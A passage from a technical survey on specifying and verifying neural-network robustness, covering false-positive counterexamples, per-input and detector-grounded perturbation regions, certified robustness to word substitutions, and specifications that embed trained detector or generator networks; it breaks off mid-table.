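### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often a counterexample from an ε-box is really a mistake. In one example, the verifier took a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6 and found a slightly altered version that the network classifies as a 6. The network has failed by the definition of local robustness, but a person looking at the altered digit would accept either answer. Afzal and colleagues call such a counterexample a false positive.

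They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three networks for each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), using 1,000 randomly chosen images from each collection. They set the tolerance to 0.03 for both collections and also tested 0.05 on MNIST. The runs produced more than 5,000 counterexamples, too many for people to examine, so a panel of other trained classifiers judged them. The MNIST panel had nine classifiers, and a label counted as reasonable if at least three of them chose it.

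The paper's headline false positive rates, 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, each come from a single network. Pooling the results from all the networks gives 5.7% for digits (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for photographs (75 of 2,231).

Afzal and colleagues then checked by hand the panel's verdicts for one network in each collection. For digits the counts were:

| | Person accepts the network's new answer | Person says the network is wrong |
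|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts the new answer | 35 | 13 |
| Panel says the network is wrong | 44 | 603 |

People judged 79 of the 695 counterexamples (11.4%) to be false positives. The paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts. For photographs, the figure was 35 of 615 (5.7%). The panel recognised fewer than half of the digits that a person would have excused.

This is fairly mild evidence against uniform sets at these small tolerances. About eight in nine counterexamples for digits were real mistakes, and the share was higher for photographs. A change of 0.03 per pixel is also too faint to turn a clear 0 into a 6, so most of the false positives probably come from digits that were already ambiguous.

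The study also tests a repair in which the panel lists the reasonable labels for the original image, and the verifier must find an altered version that the network puts outside that list. On the same digit network, the share of false positives fell to 22 of 682, or 3.2%, but the number of images with a proof of robustness rose only from 294 to 307. For most of the excused counterexamples, the verifier found a worse one nearby. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the standard property can stop verifiers from declaring a trustworthy network trustworthy, and the results support this for about a dozen images in a thousand. The repair also gives up the main attraction of the uniform approach, since the specification now depends on nine trained classifiers. On this network, the panel disagreed with a person on 57 of the 695 counterexamples.

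### Why one radius does not suit every input

Using the same ε everywhere causes some of the trouble. Suppose two inputs with different correct answers are a distance d apart. If ε is d/2 or more, their boxes overlap, and a network would have to give two answers for each input in the overlap to be correct and robust on both, which is impossible. A single ε for a whole dataset must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest pair of inputs with different answers, however isolated the other inputs are.

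In a simple example, each input is one number. The input 0.1 is a "1", while 0.2 and 0.9 are both a "7". The first two are 0.1 apart, so a common ε must be below 0.05 to keep their perturbation sets from overlapping. The input at 0.9 could have a radius of almost 0.4, because the nearest "1" is 0.8 away. At the common radius, a proof for that input covers only about an eighth of the range it could.

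An obvious remedy is to give each input its own radius, just under half the distance to the nearest input with a different label. This rule would still require only arithmetic on a labelled dataset, with no learned model.

For images, half the distance between differently labelled examples is too large a radius. Distance here means the largest change in any single pixel, and two different handwritten digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they are almost 1 apart and the radius would be almost 0.5. But Tramèr and colleagues needed changes of only 0.4 to make people see a different number. Many images that lie between the stored examples also mean something to people, and the dataset doesn't label them. Half the distance is therefore only an upper bound, and someone has to judge what the altered images show to find the right radius below it.

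*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a verifier that accepts any perturbation set made up of flat-sided pieces, so verifiers are not the obstacle to using non-uniform sets. The paper leaves it to future research to define which images look similar to the original.

Even an ideal radius for each picture would treat all its pixels alike. It would allow the same faint change to the beak and the wing, when the requirement is to allow any change to the beak and none to the wing.

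### Regions fitted to the network

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, MaRVeL, gives every pixel its own interval and sets the intervals automatically. Given a network and an input, it looks for a box on which the network's answer doesn't change and which can't grow in any direction without including a counterexample. It tries to find the largest such box, measured by the total width of the intervals.

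It starts from a box containing only the input and repeats a few steps:

1. An exact verifier checks the current box and returns its weakest points, the inputs at which the correct class has the smallest lead over a rival.
2. If the network keeps its answer throughout the box, MaRVeL widens the intervals, steering away from the weakest points.
3. If the box contains a counterexample, MaRVeL returns to the last good box and freezes the bounds that let the counterexample in.
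4. It stops when every bound is frozen or has reached the limit of the valid inputs, or when it is making too little progress.

In one example, the input is a pair of numbers, (0.075, 0.93), each allowed to lie between −1 and 1. After 90 steps, the first number may range from 0.065 to 0.878 and the second from 0.649 to 1. The first can fall by only 0.01 but rise by 0.80. An ε-box can't represent this asymmetry because it uses the same tolerance in all directions.

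Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that, on realistic data, their tool MaRVeL finds intervals 5.1 times as wide on average as those of earlier tools for the same task. Across the experiments, it needed roughly 20 times as long as those tools. For a small digit network with 100 neurons, it took about 42 minutes to compute intervals with an average width of 0.196, compared with 0.073 for the largest uniform box that the same verifier could prove. *VeNuS* presents another tool of this kind, whose regions are on average only 1.28 times as wide as ε-boxes but contain 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images, because small gains in width multiply over hundreds or thousands of pixels.

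The edges of these regions lie wherever this particular network changes its answer, regardless of what the picture shows. The regions therefore differ in shape from one picture to the next, but not in the way the beak requirement seems to need.

In image B = (1, 0.5) from the previous section's two-pixel bird example, the beak is pixel 2, and the bad network answers "bird" whenever pixel 2 is at least 0.4. The largest region around B on which the network keeps its answer lets pixel 1 take any value and pixel 2 any value from 0.4 to 1. The region stops at 0.4 because the network fails below that value, which is the failure a specification should expose. A network can't violate a region computed this way, because the region contains only inputs on which it keeps its answer.

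The good network classifies an image as "bird" if its two pixels add up to at least 0.8. In image A = (0.5, 1), the beak is pixel 1. One maximal region lets pixel 1 range from 0 to 1 and pixel 2 from 0.8 to 1. It contains every version of A with the beak hidden, so it proves the requirement for A. Another lets pixel 1 range from 0.5 to 1 and pixel 2 from 0.3 to 1, which doesn't cover a darkened beak. The widths add up to 1.2 in both cases, so a search for the largest region doesn't favor the useful one.

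A larger region doesn't show that a network is better. A network that answers "bird" to everything has the largest region possible, the whole space of images, including pictures of cats. A region from MaRVeL shows which changes a network tolerates, and a person might notice from it that the network depends heavily on the background. But to judge whether the network passes or fails on that basis, the person still has to know which pixels are the bird.

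## Locating the object in each input

A verifier accepts a query about any set of pixels, so anyone willing to mark the beak in every photograph could already check the beak requirement. Elboher and colleagues propose automating the marking without changing the verifier or its file format. Their program takes a network, a photograph and a request in plain English, and writes the numerical query for that photograph. A trained object detector computes the mask m(x) for one x at a time, so the program doesn't need a formula for m.

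### From "beak, occlude" to a query

Suppose the request is that a bird classifier should give the same answer when something hides the beak. The program handles it in five steps:

1. A language model, used as a parser, reads the request and returns an object and an operation, here "beak" and "occlude".
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, receives the word "beak" and the photograph. It returns one or more rectangles.
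3. The user looks at the rectangles and approves them.
4. A generator combines the rectangle, the operation and the original pixel values into a query.
5. An ordinary verifier answers the query.

Suppose the photograph is 224 × 224 pixels and the rectangle is 20 × 20. The rectangle covers 400 pixels, or 1,200 input values, because each pixel has three colour values. If "occlude" means that anything may appear in the rectangle, the generator lets each of these 1,200 values range from 0 to 1 and fixes the other 149,328. The postcondition is N(x′) = N(x), where N(x) is the class that the network assigns to x. Elboher and colleagues call the result a grounded specification. The same request produces a different grounded specification for the next photograph.

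The parser's only input is the request, so it can parse a request once for a whole collection of photographs. Only the detector has to run again for each photograph.

Elboher and colleagues' instructions to the parser list nine operations: remove, add noise, increase or decrease brightness, increase or decrease contrast, rotate, scale up and scale down. Their worked example uses "occlude", which isn't on the list, so the parser would have to pick the nearest match. This is probably "remove", which the instructions use for a bird whose beak and tail are missing. They use "add noise" for cars that "are not clear".

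The parser's output has no field for the size of the change. If a user asks whether a car is still recognisable with brighter wheels, the output contains "wheels" and "increase brightness", and the amount has to be supplied separately. For tables, the parser returns a column name and one of three operations (increase, decrease or change), so it drops the number in the requirement about loan applicants younger than 50.

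The postcondition also differs from what users tend to ask for. One of the sample requests is to check that a bird "is classified correctly" without its beak and tail, but N(x′) = N(x), like ordinary local robustness, only requires the prediction to stay the same, even if it is wrong. The bird classifier in the experiments has an accuracy of 74.58%, so the original prediction is wrong for about one photograph in four. If the photographs are labelled, users can simply skip those that the network misclassifies to begin with.

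### How often the rectangles were right

Elboher and colleagues tested the program on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Statlog, a collection of records of 1,000 loan applicants. They used two small commercial language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, as parsers. Parsing was easier than the other steps, and 85% to 100% of the outputs were correct.

Finding the objects was much harder. Grounding DINO scores each rectangle and also scores how well it matches the words, and the user sets a minimum for both scores. Elboher and colleagues tried "tight" minimums of 0.35 and 0.25 and a "loose" minimum of 0.15 for both. The loose setting returns more rectangles, including some that are far too big, so the program then deletes any rectangle that completely encloses another. If the detector has marked both the whole bird and its beak, only the beak remains.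 (The same rule would delete the rectangle around a lorry if a smaller car stood in front of it and the detector had marked both.)

| Setting | Rectangles correct |
|---|---|
| Tight | 23–38% |
| Loose | 55% |
| At least one configuration correct | 83% |

The 83% is the share of cases in which at least one setting produced the right rectangles. It is not the accuracy of a program that someone could run, because somebody would have to know which setting was right in each case. Out of 100 cases, the loose setting would get 55 right, another 28 would be right only under some other setting, and 17 would be wrong under all of them.

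The user could supply the missing knowledge when approving the output in step 3. A person who saw the output of every configuration could choose the right one in 83 cases and would have to draw the rectangle by hand in the other 17. That is reasonable for a few photographs, but at five seconds each, looking through all of CUB-200-2011 would take more than 16 hours, and the person would be doing much of the detector's work. Without a person, more than four in ten queries from the loose setting would be about the wrong part of the picture.

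Beaks are roughly triangular, so the corners of even a correct rectangle contain sky, leaves or part of the bird's face. The specification allows these to vary along with the beak. Elboher and colleagues plan to replace the rectangles with regions that follow an object's outline.

The paper does not report how many requests these percentages are based on, so it's hard to know how reliable the differences are. It also says little about verification, the last step of its pipeline. The abstract says that the approach "successfully verifies complex semantic specifications", and the paper shows one counterexample for a photograph of a bird. But it doesn't name the verifier or report how many queries the verifier proved, refuted or gave up on.

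This is a serious omission, because these queries could be difficult for verifiers to answer. The classifier is ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, and hiding a beak in the way described above lets 1,200 inputs take any value. Bounds that start out so wide can easily become too loose to prove anything. The experiments support the claim that software can write queries about beaks and locates the beak correctly about half the time. The paper has almost no evidence on whether verifiers can answer enough of these queries to be useful.

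### Louder drilling

Elboher and colleagues describe the same pipeline for sound but didn't implement it. In their example, a network should still detect a siren when the drilling gets louder. The parser would extract "drilling noise" and the instruction to make it louder. A sound event detector, which looks for whatever sound a phrase describes, would return when the drilling starts and stops, say 4 seconds and 7 seconds. The generator would then write a query that allows the volume to rise between those times.

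Start and stop times are enough if the siren is silent while the drill runs. They aren't enough if the sounds overlap, because a microphone records the sum of the two. Suppose that at some instant the siren contributes 0.2 to the signal and the drill 0.1, so the recorded value is 0.3. Doubling the volume of the whole recording gives 0.6, but the siren is still twice as loud as the drill. Doubling only the drill would give 0.4. To compute that, the generator needs the drill's share of the 0.3, which the detector doesn't provide.

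So the pipeline would need another model to separate the sounds in just the cases that make the requirement interesting. This problem mostly doesn't arise in photographs, because an opaque object hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel shows only one of the two.

### Recolouring faces

The idea of running a detector before writing the query predates the language-model parser. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs* for what they call entity-based properties. For example, a self-driving car's steering angle shouldn't depend on the colour of another vehicle. They point to a fatal crash that involved a light-coloured truck.

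The framework has three stages. First, a segmentation model, which labels individual pixels instead of drawing rectangles, finds the region R that the entity occupies. A transformation then defines how the entity may change. Finally, the framework encodes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, as OccRob and VeriS do.

Toledo and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies the gender of a person from a photograph of the face. Its answer should not depend on skin colour or on hair colour. They used 8,417 photographs, and a small segmentation network divided each one into face, hair and background. The extra layers take five numbers, four for a colour and one for the strength A with which the colour mixes into the region. For a single colour channel with target value c, this is DeepCert's haze formula restricted to the region R:

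x′ᵢ = (1 − A)xᵢ + Ac for every pixel i in R, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ elsewhere.

Bright parts stay brighter than dark ones, so the face keeps its shading. Toledo and colleagues limited A so that the region never became a flat patch of colour. They allowed any colour for hair, including green, but kept faces within a palette of estimated skin tones.

They then ran three falsifiers, programs that search for a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. The falsifiers found a skin colour that changed the network's answer for 437 faces (5.2%) and a hair colour that did so for 502 (6.0%). These are real failures, at least where the segmentation was right. For the other 7,980 faces in the skin-colour test, the falsifiers found no counterexample, but a proof that none exists might have been impossible for many of them.

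The formula is difficult for a verifier because A and c are both unknown, which makes the product Ac nonlinear. In the single-channel version, replacing Ac with a new variable u removes this problem. Since c lies between 0 and 1, u can be anything from 0 to A, and the formula becomes x′ᵢ = xᵢ − Axᵢ + u. The original pixel xᵢ is known, so this is linear in A and u, and a verifier that accepts linear constraints could try to prove the specification. The version in the experiments uses the printer's colours cyan, magenta, yellow and black, and converting these to screen colours adds more products.

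The study also shows why a detector is useful. Toledo and colleagues estimate that marking all the pictures by hand would take about 500 person-days, whereas their program generated all the properties in under 30 minutes. Their estimate assumes 24-hour working days and 90 minutes per picture, which seems far too long for outlining one face. Even at two minutes per face, though, the job would take 280 hours.

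They warn that a verifier could give false guarantees if the segmentation is wrong. Their framework's only remedy is to discard regions that the segmentation model is unsure about.

### Why "remove" is harder to define than "recolour"

Finding the beak settles where the picture may change. The user must also decide what may appear there, and the choice of operation affects the query at least as much as the choice of rectangle. For a 20 × 20 rectangle in a colour photograph, the options look like this:

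| Operation | Numbers that vary | What someone must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten | 1 | the largest change |
| Cover with a patch of one colour | 3 | the range of colours |
| Tint | 4 | the colours and the greatest strength |
| Add noise | 1,200 | the tolerance ε |
| Allow any appearance | 1,200 | nothing |
| Remove | depends on the definition | what was behind the object |

A program can recolour an object using only the photograph, because it computes each new pixel from the old one. To remove an object, it has to show what was behind it, which the camera never recorded. Toledo and colleagues call removal "extremely challenging" for this reason. Rotating or shrinking an object causes the same problem, because it uncovers some of the background. A beak is especially strange to remove because it hides both the leaves behind it and the place where it joins the face, and nobody has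 a clear idea of what a bird without a beak should look like.

Filling the rectangle with a fixed shade of grey would leave a single image in the perturbation set, which can be checked by running the network once, without a verifier. If the network misclassifies that image, the reason may be that its training data contained no birds with grey rectangles on their faces, not that it needs the beak to classify the image correctly.

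One could also allow any appearance, as in the walk-through above. This set includes the grey square and every possible background, so a proof would cover any reasonable meaning of "remove". But it also includes pictures in which the rectangle contains a different beak, and if a sparrow is given the hooked beak of a parrot, the network's answer may reasonably change. A user who asks what happens when the beak is hidden probably isn't asking about replacing it with another one. Allowing any appearance in effect requires that the network's answer not depend on the beak, and a good bird classifier may well fail that test.

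A third option is a generative model that paints in a plausible background. The perturbation set then depends on what that model can produce.

How much harm an oversized rectangle does also depends on the operation. If any appearance is allowed inside the rectangle, the perturbation set for the whole head contains the one for the beak, so by the monotonicity lemma a proof for the head also covers the beak. But a query that brightens the whole head by a single amount includes no picture in which only the beak is brighter, so a proof for the head doesn't cover brightening the beak alone.

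### Words and their substitutes

In text, the first half of the task is trivial, because a program can find every word in a sentence without a detector. The remaining half is to decide which other words may replace a given word, and this depends on the rest of the sentence.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) worked with networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For a review x, they defined a set S(x, i) of words that may appear at position i, including the original word. The perturbation set contains every review formed by choosing one word from S(x, i) at each position i. The median number of variants per review is 10³¹, which is too many to test individually.

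They build S(x, i) in two steps. They first take up to eight nearest neighbours of the word in a table of word vectors, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The table comes from a method that moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. They then use a language model to score the review with each candidate in place, and discard candidates that make the text much less likely. The procedure is the same for every review, but the result depends on the word and its surroundings. In the form T(x, θ, g(x)), the word vectors and the language model together serve as g, as the beak detector did for birds.

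The definition also uses the original review as the fixed point of reference. An earlier attack by other researchers swapped words one at a time and recomputed the candidates after every swap. One change could then allow or forbid another, and a word could drift far from its original meaning through several replacements. The resulting set of possible reviews is hard to write down and even harder to verify.

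To get a query, Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box around the vectors of the allowed words. If the vectors at some position are (0.6, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), the first number may range from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. The box also contains (0.8, 0.6), which isn't the vector of any allowed word, so a proof covers more than it has to. Bound propagation works on this box as it does on images.

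They trained networks specifically to keep these bounds tight. Their best network was proven correct on every variant of 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. A search for damaging substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of the reviews were robust but unproven. An ordinarily trained network of the same type was only 7.9% accurate under the same attack, and one of its failures came from changing "found" to "discovered" in a sentence about a bad film. The robust network was less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 81% compared with 89%.

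Jia and colleagues also considered a uniform alternative, in which neighbouring words always have the same vector. The network couldn't tell such words apart, so it would be robust to swapping them without a proof. But neighbours have neighbours of their own, and merging them all put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This is also a problem for the semantic invariance of Seshia and colleagues, which assumes that someone can sort inputs into groups with the same meaning. Similarity doesn't provide such groups, because a chain of similar words can lead from a word to its opposite.

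### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

The proofs are only as useful as the sets S(x, i), and these turned out to contain many odd words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the candidates that various attacks use. One attack takes them from WordNet, which lists a word's synonyms separately for each of its meanings, but the attack ignores which meaning is intended. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", so "commend" is a fair replacement, but WordNet also offers "urge", which belongs to another meaning. Of the 26,600 words that the attack replaced in news articles, 75.4% got a synonym for the wrong meaning and about 20% got one for the right meaning.

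The type of word vectors that Jia and colleagues used did worse. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms for the right meaning and 1.01 for a wrong one. Another 1.55 were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, and the remaining 27 or so were none of these.

The film-review results still have value. Jia and colleagues took at most eight neighbours and filtered them with a language model, so their sets are probably cleaner. Substitutes also don't have to be synonyms for this task, since replacing "comedy" with "drama" changes what a review says about the film but not whether the reviewer liked it. Still, some counterexamples will be reviews that no longer say the same thing, and the proof doesn't cover real synonyms that aren't among the eight neighbours.

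Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, moved from single words to whole sentences. One of their networks has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question some laws may require the chatbot to answer truthfully. Users can phrase this question in almost any way ("Aren't you a chatbot?"). A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the network classifies that list.

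An ε-box around such a list is easy to define, but most of the points in it don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues compared ε-boxes with boxes drawn around a question and several altered versions of it, in which words were missing, repeated or in a different order. They then generated 144,500 new variants of the questions and counted how many fell inside one of the boxes:

| Box around each question | New variants inside | Boxes proved |
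|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Around altered versions | 47.67% | 1.80% |

Nearly all of the smallest boxes are provable, but they contain almost no new variants. In a second collection, of medical questions, boxes of that size contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. A user who chose boxes only by the share of proofs would pick these and get guarantees that cover almost none of the sentences people will type.

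The other two kinds of box have about the same volume, so the higher figures in the last row come from where that volume lies. Part of this advantage arises because the new variants were made with some of the same alterations that shaped the boxes. The 47.67% also counts all the boxes, whether or not the verifier proved them. The verifier in the table, ERAN, is fast but imprecise. Marabou, which is more precise, proved 11.69% of the boxes in the last row, and 45.12% after Casadio and colleagues trained the network on those boxes.

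They also checked whether alterations preserve the meaning. Vicuna-13b, a small language model from 2023, rephrased questions, and two people judged the results. For the questions about robots, one judge thought 78% of the rephrasings still belonged to the same class and the other thought 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. The model rephrased the medical query "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" Current language models would surely do better, but the judges disagreed mostly because some sentences leave people unsure whether the user is asking about a robot.

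Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, classify many copies of a sentence with randomly chosen substitutes and take a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no allowed substitution can change the result. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks that are too large for bound propagation, and Ye and colleagues used it to certify the language model BERT. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the copies are a random sample. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) instead trains networks to be less sensitive to substitutions, which raises their certified accuracy.

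*CluCERT* (2025) extends the sampling approach to ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered copies of each input, and applies it to school mathematics problems as well as reviews and news. It takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, nearest neighbours and lists of specialist vocabulary. The networks are much larger than in 2019, but the substitutes still come largely from the two kinds of source that Chiang and Lee criticised.

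## Putting trained networks into the specification

When a detector locates the beak before verification starts, the verifier receives only the result, as bounds on certain pixels. The detector could instead be part of the specification, and the verifier would analyse it together with the network under test. This would help because nobody can write a short formula for a beak or a stop sign, but a network trained to recognise one is itself a formula. The formula is very long, but it consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, which verifiers already handle.

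A specification can use a trained network to determine when a requirement applies or to generate the altered inputs on which the requirement must hold.

### If one network detects a stop sign, the other must brake

Suppose a network f receives the picture from a car's front camera and answers "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". It must decelerate whenever there is a stop sign ahead. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose training a second network, g, whose only task is to detect stop signs. They call g a specification network. The requirement is then

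if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Their specification language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), writes this in three parts:

```
{ x₁ = x₂ }
y₁ ← f(x₁)  ∧  y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }
```

The first line is the precondition, which here gives both networks the same picture. The second runs the networks and names their outputs. The third is the postcondition, and it may refer to any of the inputs and outputs. A specification can include several specification networks, and it can run one network on two different inputs, so NESAL can also express local robustness and fairness. Every variable ranges over all possible values unless the precondition restricts it.

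To check such a property, Xie and colleagues write each network as a list of constraints, as exact solvers do, and combine the lists. They add the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, so any solution is a counterexample.

Take a "picture" that is a single number x between 0 and 1, measuring how much red it contains. Let g answer "yes" when x is at least 0.6, and let f decelerate when ReLU(2x − 1) is at least 0.3. The solver looks for numbers x and u with

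0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  x ≥ 0.6,  u = ReLU(2x − 1),  u < 0.3

and finds x = 0.62, which gives u = 0.24. The two networks disagree about this picture, but nothing in the query shows which of them is wrong. (If both were wrong in the same way, the solver would find nothing.)

Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, which at the time could not take a query with several networks. They extended its input language, tracked which constraint belongs to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples, but left the solver almost unchanged. Ladner and colleagues report that the current query format allows several networks.

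The method needs a good g, and Xie and colleagues suggest three sources. Users can train one on different data from the tested network, preferably with a different architecture. Researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, as they do with datasets. Regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could publish reference networks. A published reference network and any mistakes it contains would in effect become part of the regulation.

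### What the first experiments proved

The experiments from 2022 were much smaller than the driving example. The tested networks classified MNIST digits or the first ten types of sign in a German traffic sign collection, with the signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues checked three properties:

- Agreement: if g detects class c, f must answer c.
- Confidence: if an input resembles the training data and f answers c, the score for c must exceed roughly the average of the other scores by a chosen margin.
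- Equivalence: f and g must produce the same scores, up to a small tolerance.

For the confidence property, g is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and then reproduce them. An input counts as familiar if every pixel of the reproduction matches the original to within a tolerance. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

| Property | Data | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in g | Result |
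|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | digits | 30 | 30 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| Agreement | signs | 36 | 15 | all proved |
| Confidence | digits | 10 | 10 | counterexamples |
| Confidence | signs | 10 | 10 | counterexamples |
| Equivalence | digits | 60 | 60 | counterexamples |
| Equivalence | signs | 105 | 105 | counterexamples |

With five differently trained sets of networks, this made 2,200 verification tasks. The verifier ran on a laptop processor and finished all but one within the 30-minute limit. The paper gives running times only as cumulative curves. Only 50 tasks ended in a proof, and these were the ten sign classes for each of the five sets.

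Those 50 proofs are surprising because the precondition is "true", so they cover every possible input, including random noise, and one wouldn't expect two separately trained networks to agree on all of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the images is responsible. A less welcome explanation is that g never detects its class, which would make the agreement property hold automatically. A detector with 15 hidden neurons for one type of sign might well have learned to output "no" every time. The paper doesn't report how accurate the specification networks were, so both explanations remain open. Running each g on the test images would have shown whether it ever detects its class.

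The formula for the confidence property is weaker than its description in words, which requires the network to classify familiar inputs correctly and with high confidence. The formula does not include the correct class, so a network that misclassifies these inputs with high confidence also satisfies it.

Still, this property gave the most useful result. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples looked like random noise, and Xie and colleagues found none that resembled a digit. The two examples they show with the autoencoder look much more like something a person might have written. A trained network can therefore keep a verifier's search close to realistic inputs, at least for 14 × 14 digits and ten hidden neurons.

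### The beak requirement with a mask network

If g is a yes-or-no detector, the specification can require f to answer "bird" whenever g detects a bird with a hidden beak. Requiring the right species is harder, because g would have to identify the species of birds whose beaks are hidden, and anyone who had such a network would probably use it instead of f.

NESAL can do better than this, although Xie and colleagues didn't try it. The beak requirement needs a mask m(x), which returns a tolerance for each pixel of x, and a segmentation network can stand in for m:

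```
{ every pixel of x and x′ is between 0 and 1 }
y ← f(x)  ∧  y′ ← f(x′)  ∧  m ← g(x)
{ if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ mᵢ for every i,
  then y and y′ have the same highest-scoring class }
```

This is the general property, with x as a variable. The detectors in the previous section could only produce one instance of it for each photograph.

It works on the two-pixel birds. In A = (0.5, 1) the beak is pixel 1, and in B = (1, 0.5) it is pixel 2, so the beak is always the darker pixel. A mask network with two ReLUs is enough:

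m₁ = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  m₂ = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

This gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. If the precondition limits x to these two images, the specification accepts the good network, which requires the pixels to add up to 0.8, and rejects the bad one, which uses only pixel 2. A specification that used the same pixels for every image could not do both.

However, if x can be any image, the good network fails too. At x = (0.4, 0.6), the mask lets pixel 1 change by up to 0.4, so x′ can be (0, 0.6), and the sum drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The specification allows this x because it doesn't require x to be a picture of a bird. Restricting x to realistic pictures would require adding another network, such as an autoencoder.

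For real photographs, the query would then contain two copies of the classifier, plus a segmentation network and an autoencoder. The largest queries in the 2022 experiments had 210 hidden neurons in total. The specification would still apply to whatever the segmentation network marks as a beak, whether or not it is one.

### Letting a network draw the variants

A mask specifies where a picture may change but not what the result should look like. This made "remove" hard to specify, since a photograph doesn't show what is behind the beak. A generator can specify both. It is a trained network G(x, z) that takes the original picture x and a short list of numbers z, called latent numbers, and produces one altered picture for each z. The perturbation set is all the pictures G produces from x as z ranges over a small box.

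The verifier treats the generator G and the classifier f as one network, f(G(x, z)), with x fixed and z as the input. Verifiers already did this for occlusion and echoes, but people wrote those extra layers by hand, whereas the generator's layers are trained.

For the two-pixel birds, the mask from above can be turned into a generator:

G(x, z) = (max(z, m₂), max(z, m₁)),  0 ≤ z ≤ 1

The result is (z, 1) for A and (1, z) for B, which are the versions with the beak hidden. A network can compute the maximum because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The query has one input no matter how many pixels the beak covers.

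A trained generator would only approximate this, and it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose its training pictures contained no dark objects in front of beaks, so it never makes the beak darker than 0.4. The bad network answers "bird" whenever pixel 2 is at least 0.4, so it passes. Or suppose the generator sometimes darkens the rest of the bird too and turns A into (0, 0.7). The good network fails on this picture, although nothing is wrong with the network.

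### Training a generator on pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, showed how to learn a perturbation set from examples. The training data are pairs of an original picture and a changed version, so nobody has to describe the change in words or formulas. One of their datasets has a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting.

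Their method, a conditional variational autoencoder, trains three networks together:

1. An encoder receives both pictures of a pair and summarises the change as a range of likely values for z.
2. The generator receives the original and a z from that range, and has to reproduce the changed picture.
3. A third network, the prior, receives only the original and has to predict the range that the encoder chose.

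Training penalises errors in the reproduced picture and differences between the encoder's range and the prior's. Afterwards the encoder can be thrown away. The prior gives a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each latent number, and the perturbation set is

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + uσ(x)) : ‖u‖ ≤ r}.

In this formula u measures how far a variant is from the average one, in standard deviations, and the user chooses the limit r.

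The set depends on what the picture shows because both remaining networks take the picture as input. A lamp on the left brightens the left side of a chair, and the chair covers different pixels in every scene. A generator that did not use x would produce the wrong output for most of the training pairs.

Training a generator to hide the beak would require pairs of photographs, one with the beak visible and one with it hidden. Someone could make these by painting over the beak in a few thousand pictures, and the generator would then have to learn to find beaks by itself. The verifier would check whether the classifier gives the same answer on every picture that the generator produces from a given photograph. This check would not cover ways of hiding a beak that were missing from the pairs.

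Wong and Kolter mainly used their sets to train classifiers. They also certified some classifiers by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

### Proofs over generated digits and photographs

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues replaced the sampling with proofs. They trained generators of this kind for changes such as rotation, blur and fog, joined them to classifiers, and ran the verifier Marabou on the combined networks. This work is also the seventh chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

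The generators caused a technical problem because they end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped curves that turn any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid has no straight pieces for a solver to consider separately, and a generator has one sigmoid for each output value (784 for a digit, 3,072 for a small colour photograph).

Wu and colleagues enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, as bound propagation does with a ReLU. If the solver returns a counterexample, they check whether it lies on the real curves. If it doesn't, they add a bent line that touches the curve and cuts off the false point, and run the solver again. They add at most 30 such lines in the first round and double that maximum in each later round. This raised the largest provable limit on u by 5% to 13% compared with a search that kept the original straight lines.

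They tried three limits on the first 100 test images that each classifier got right, with 20 minutes per image. These are the numbers of images with a proof, for some of the changes:

| Change | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
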